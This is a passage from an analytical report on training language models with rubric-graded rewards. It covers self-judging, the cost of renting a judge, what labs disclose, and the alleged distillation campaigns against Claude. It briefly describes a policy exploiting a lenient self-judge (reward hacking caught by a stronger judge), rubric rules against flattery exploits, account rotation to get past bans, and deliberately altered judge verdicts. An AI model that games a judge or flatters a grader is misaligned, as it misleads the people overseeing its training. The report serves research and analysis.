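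The judge also had seven general guidelines, such as giving enough detail and avoiding unnecessary cost. For each criterion, it listed the guidelines that the relevant part of the plan broke, and the criterion counted as met only if it listed none. Goel and colleagues had found that models of this size were too lenient when they graded directly, so the prompt told the judge to list the plan's weaknesses before grading.

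The gains also appeared when humans evaluated the plans. Twenty-five experts compared plans for 100 machine learning goals, three to a goal, and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. They gave the trained model an average score of 7.9 out of 10 and the untrained one 7.3. In tests that also covered medicine and other fields, three frontier models acting as graders scored the trained models 12% to 22% higher in relative terms.

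But the self-judge's scores for cost and effort kept improving during training, while those of a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, got worse. The human experts agreed with Claude, preferring the trained model's plan on feasibility only 36% of the time. The two judges' overall scores also began to diverge after about step 120, a warning Goel and colleagues would not have had from the self-judge alone. They used the model from step 100.

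A smaller model could also judge itself. Qwen3-4B went from meeting 12.0% of criteria to 21.7% in 100 steps with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, as graded by Claude. It reached 23.3% in 200 steps with the 30-billion-parameter judge. Self-judging gave 86% of the larger judge's gain in half the steps, compared with two thirds of the best gain in Zhou and colleagues' medical runs.

In other tests by Goel and colleagues, the best setup for Qwen3-4B, again with the larger judge, reached 29.7%. It reached 20.9% without the goal-specific criteria and 19.8% without the general guidelines. The guidelines were part of the judge prompt, so someone who copied only the rubrics would have kept 44% of the gain. The final grading used the same guidelines, so these results probably exaggerate their importance.

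### Who gains from a bare rubric

Self-distillation raises the value of a bare rubric most for someone with a small budget and a model that already follows instructions well. They don't need the original judge, its prompt or the aggregation rule. They also don't need the size of each criterion's weight, since Rezaei and colleagues don't give their teacher the weights. They still need to know which weights are negative, because Rezaei and colleagues' prompt presents every criterion as something a good answer should satisfy. With the bicarbonate rubric, that prompt would instruct the teacher not to mention the risks of overcorrection. Bablani and colleagues avoid this by listing separately what an answer should and should not do.

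To check in advance whether the method is likely to work, a copier can have the model answer a few dozen questions with and without the rubric. If the rubric barely improves the answers, the teacher has little to teach the student. A large improvement is encouraging but no guarantee, because the student may lack the knowledge that the teacher takes from the criteria. On medical questions like those in training, the copier can expect most of the gain a good judge would bring. In science, results so far range from about an eighth to a half of that gain.

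Self-judging suits a copier who can't rent a stronger judge but whose model is good at checking answers. It also suits a laboratory training the most capable model available, because no stronger judge exists. That laboratory would need human experts to find the blind spots that Claude found for Goel and colleagues.

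## What laboratories disclose, rent and copy

Someone who copies a commercial laboratory's rubric has to find out which judge model the laboratory used and get access to it. Laboratories' reports on their own models rarely give enough detail to identify the judge. Renting a judge model costs little, but the provider can refuse or end access.

### What comes with a published rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench is the most complete release. OpenAI published the rubrics, the judge prompt, the name of the judge model (GPT-4.1) and the physicians' verdicts it used to check the judge. But those verdicts cover only the general criteria, so a copier can't use them to check a judge on the criteria written for single conversations. HealthBench is a test, and its release doesn't reveal which rubrics or judges OpenAI uses in training.

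Gunjal and colleagues made their datasets for training. The datasets contain the rubrics but no expert verdicts on whether answers meet the criteria. The paper names the training judge but prints only one of its two judge prompts.

Reports on production models contain less. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a model that judges its own answers in pairs, using rubrics. Moonshot prints the general rubrics but not those its staff wrote for particular instructions. Two of the printed rules guard against known exploits by forbidding an answer to open with praise for the user or to explain why it is a good answer. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek says only that a generative reward model scores general tasks, with separate rubrics for each prompt.

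| Release | Rubric text | Judge | Judge prompt | Labels for checking the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | all | GPT-4.1 | yes | for general criteria |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | about 40,000 questions | GPT-4o-mini | for overall ratings only | no |
| *Kimi K2* | general rubrics only | the policy itself | no | no |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | no | a generative reward model, not identified | no | no |

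Labels are most often missing, followed by the judge prompt. However, both production reports also leave out the rubrics for individual prompts, so these laboratories do not publish their rubrics while withholding their judges. Moonshot even released the weights of Kimi K2, so a copier can download a version of the judge but not the rubrics it applied.

An unpublished rubric or judge prompt isn't necessarily valuable. A laboratory may withhold a rubric because the rubric repeats private details from a user's prompt, or leave out a judge prompt because few readers would want it. Some withheld rubrics may also be easy to replace, as Gunjal and colleagues' runs with model-written rubrics suggest.

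### Anthropic's allegation against DeepSeek

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) contains the most specific public claim that one laboratory used another's model as a rubric judge. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

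Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and said they targeted reasoning, censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, and rubric-based grading that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". It did not say how many involved grading.

Anthropic said the accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and that it had traced them to specific DeepSeek researchers through request metadata. The post includes no logs, rubrics or grading prompts, so outsiders can't check the attribution or tell what Claude was grading. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it used the allegation to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

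*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off, using its AI tools* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published the next day, included no reply from the three companies. It described sceptical commentators online who pointed to Anthropic's own disputes over training data, including a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Those disputes don't bear on whether DeepSeek used Claude as a judge.

In June, after Anthropic had made a similar accusation against Alibaba, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published a response, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to curb China's technological progress. Neither point is about the grading. Alibaba had not responded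 to the newspaper's questions.

### How far 150,000 exchanges would go

Nathan Lambert, who wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, thinks 150,000 samples are too few to matter much. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that they would be only a small part of a substantive experiment. He guesses that a small team at DeepSeek was trying out some rubrics, and he expects a negligible effect on the company's next large model. He considers it "extremely unlikely" that Claude supplied rewards during a live training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts.

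Lambert's comparison with ordinary training data supports him. He estimates that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At the same length, DeepSeek's exchanges would contain about 1% as many tokens, but grading exchanges are probably shorter.

For a judge, the number of graded answers is more informative than the number of tokens. If each exchange graded one answer and the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt, the 150,000 exchanges would cover about 9,400 prompts once, less than half the prompts in one of Gunjal and colleagues' datasets. Those 150,000 gradings would equal about 15% of the number in Mahmoud and colleagues' long medical run. If Claude instead judged one criterion per exchange and each rubric had eight criteria, the exchanges would cover fewer than 1,200 prompts.

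The same number is close to the 164,000 examples on which the Meta and Yale researchers trained their judge, and far more than the 500 graded answers that Xie and colleagues used to train a useful one. A campaign too small to improve a large model directly could therefore be large enough to train or calibrate a judge. These comparisons do not show what DeepSeek did, and grading could be a small fraction of the total.

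Lambert also argues that distillation is becoming harder as reinforcement learning grows in importance, because a policy has to learn from answers it wrote itself. Another model can still grade those answers, so grading is one of the parts of reinforcement learning that a laboratory can most easily get from outside.

### Later allegations

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made much larger claims. It attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. At that rate, the 150,000 exchanges in the first allegation would have taken a little over four hours. But Anthropic described the July traffic as an effort to collect Claude's reasoning and its answers to DeepSeek's customers, and didn't mention rubric grading.

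Anthropic did report that two other Chinese companies used Claude for grading. It said Zhipu used Claude to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data, and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade answers from another American laboratory's model. It said Xiaomi used Claude to judge the quality of certain answers. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Zhipu and over 400,000 to Xiaomi, but again did not say how many involved grading or whether Claude was given rubrics.

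The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the general accusation in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies, including DeepSeek. Its list of what DeepSeek took from American models includes legal tasks, writing and agent functions, but not grading. It also places DeepSeek's use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Anthropic released the model in late September 2025. The advisory therefore adds little evidence about the use of Claude as a judge.

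### The price of a rented judge

Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on judge fees in one run, which gives a starting point for estimating the price of renting a judge. In each of 50 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts, or 12,800 answers in all. The rubrics averaged 7.44 criteria, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, assessed one criterion per call, so the $12 paid for about 95,000 verdicts, at roughly a tenth of a cent per answer.

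The table scales several prices to a million graded answers, about the number Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run needed. The two figures from *Judging the Judges* assume 6,400 answers per run, the average in four of that study's later runs. The last row uses Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.6, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and assumes 2,000 input and 500 output tokens per answer.

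| Judge and method | Basis for the price | Cost of a million graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one overall rating | *Judging the Judges* | $160 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one call per criterion | Rao and Callison-Burch | $940 |
| GPT-4o, one overall rating | *Judging the Judges* | $2,900 |
| GPT-4o, a verdict on each criterion | Xie and colleagues | $4,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, explained verdicts in one call | list price | $22,500 |

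These are estimates for short answers and rubrics of ordinary length. Mahmoud and colleagues' science run needed 1.6 million gradings, so it would cost about 60% more. A developer also has to pay for failed runs and for testing settings. At these lengths, 150,000 gradings by Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $3,400, a trivial sum for a large laboratory.

Long answers raise the estimate. The coding agents' records in Peng and colleagues' benchmark average 49,400 tokens, so having Claude Opus 4.6 read a million of them once would cost about $247,000, excluding the cost of writing verdicts. With one call per criterion, the judge would read each record several times, and the total could exceed a million dollars unless the provider charged less for repeated text.

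A low price also doesn't guarantee a useful run. The policy that Rao and Callison-Burch trained improved from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 validation prompts by step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. About half of the $12 paid for steps after the best checkpoint. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers from the untrained policy and the step-25 policy, the step-25 policy scored 0.023 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

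### Leaked grading material

The best-described leak from a laboratory concerns human graders. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, the reporter Cox (2026) described internal OpenAI material, including instruction guides for contractors and the rating system they use. The contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several ChatGPT answers. Among other things, they train ChatGPT to flatter users less and not to present itself as human.

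Cox quotes one line from a guide, which calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". A copier could put that line into a judge prompt, but in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with generic standards like this one did worse than those trained with prompt-specific criteria. The copier would also still lack the contractors' judgment, and two people or two judge models could easily disagree about how much warmth is appropriate.

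Mercor, which hires people to produce training data and works with companies including OpenAI, confirmed a breach in April (Nolan, 2026). The intruders may have obtained details of data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies (The Next Web, 2026). Labelling protocols could help a copier calibrate a judge model, because they may state conventions that a rubric leaves out. But neither report specifies that the stolen data included rubrics, judge prompts or graded answers.

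The alleged price of the data suggests how much a copier could save. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* gives a price of $1 million for non-exclusive use, while Mercor pays its contractors over $1.5 million a day. At that rate, the contractors earn the cost of the million gradings by GPT-4o in about five minutes. The comparison is crude because they do many kinds of work, but expert labour is clearly a much larger expense than a rented judge.

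### How providers limit a copier

If the copier rents the same judge the developer used, with the same prompt and settings, the rubric's portability should be close to 1, but only while the provider allows access to that model. A provider can restrict access in several ways, which affect training differently.

Terms of use are the weakest barrier in practice. Providers have long prohibited customers from using outputs to build competing models, but Interconnects reports no action against smaller developers who did so. The law is also unsettled. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article that argues for sanctions, calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs count as trade secrets. A company that needs a reliable judge for months may still avoid a provider whose terms forbid that use.

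Bans and identity checks interrupt access. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and it now requires some suspicious accounts to verify their users. Just Security reports that in the campaigns Anthropic described, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. That delay matters little to someone collecting answers for later training. But in a live training run, the model can't be updated until the judge's verdicts arrive, so the copier has to wait or switch to another judge, which would change the reward partway through.

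Altered responses could do more damage than a ban. The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that providers "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers. If a provider reversed a random share $\varepsilon$ of a judge's verdicts, the judge's $t-f$ would become

$$t'-f' = (1-2\varepsilon)(t-f)$$

Reversing 10% of verdicts would lower a $t-f$ of 0.84 to 0.67, which would slow training but not change its direction. A provider that altered verdicts only for certain topics or styles of answer could push the policy towards worse answers while the copier's reward kept rising. Regularly regrading a fixed set of labelled answers might reveal the change, unless the provider altered verdicts only on kinds of answer missing from that set.

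Hiding a judge model's reasoning mainly hinders people who want to build a replacement. Anthropic reports that Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model. Someone who copies a rubric can still pay for Claude's verdicts, but the Meta and Yale results suggest that a replacement judge trained without the original's full reasoning may fail in a long training run.

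Even the name of a rented model may not identify the judge. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If so, a researcher who rented Kimi as a judge at that time could have unknowingly trained on Claude's verdicts, and repeating the run later with the real Kimi might produce a different policy. Providers also withdraw old versions, and the copier then has to check the judge again.

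A downloaded judge avoids all of these limits. On the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, the open model GPT-OSS-120B matched their reference panel almost as often as GPT-5 did. Losing access to a commercial judge should therefore matter little to a laboratory that has copied similar rubrics. It would matter more for criteria that open models apply poorly, such as those used to grade long records of agents' coding work, and for a laboratory whose calibration labels apply only to the model it was renting.
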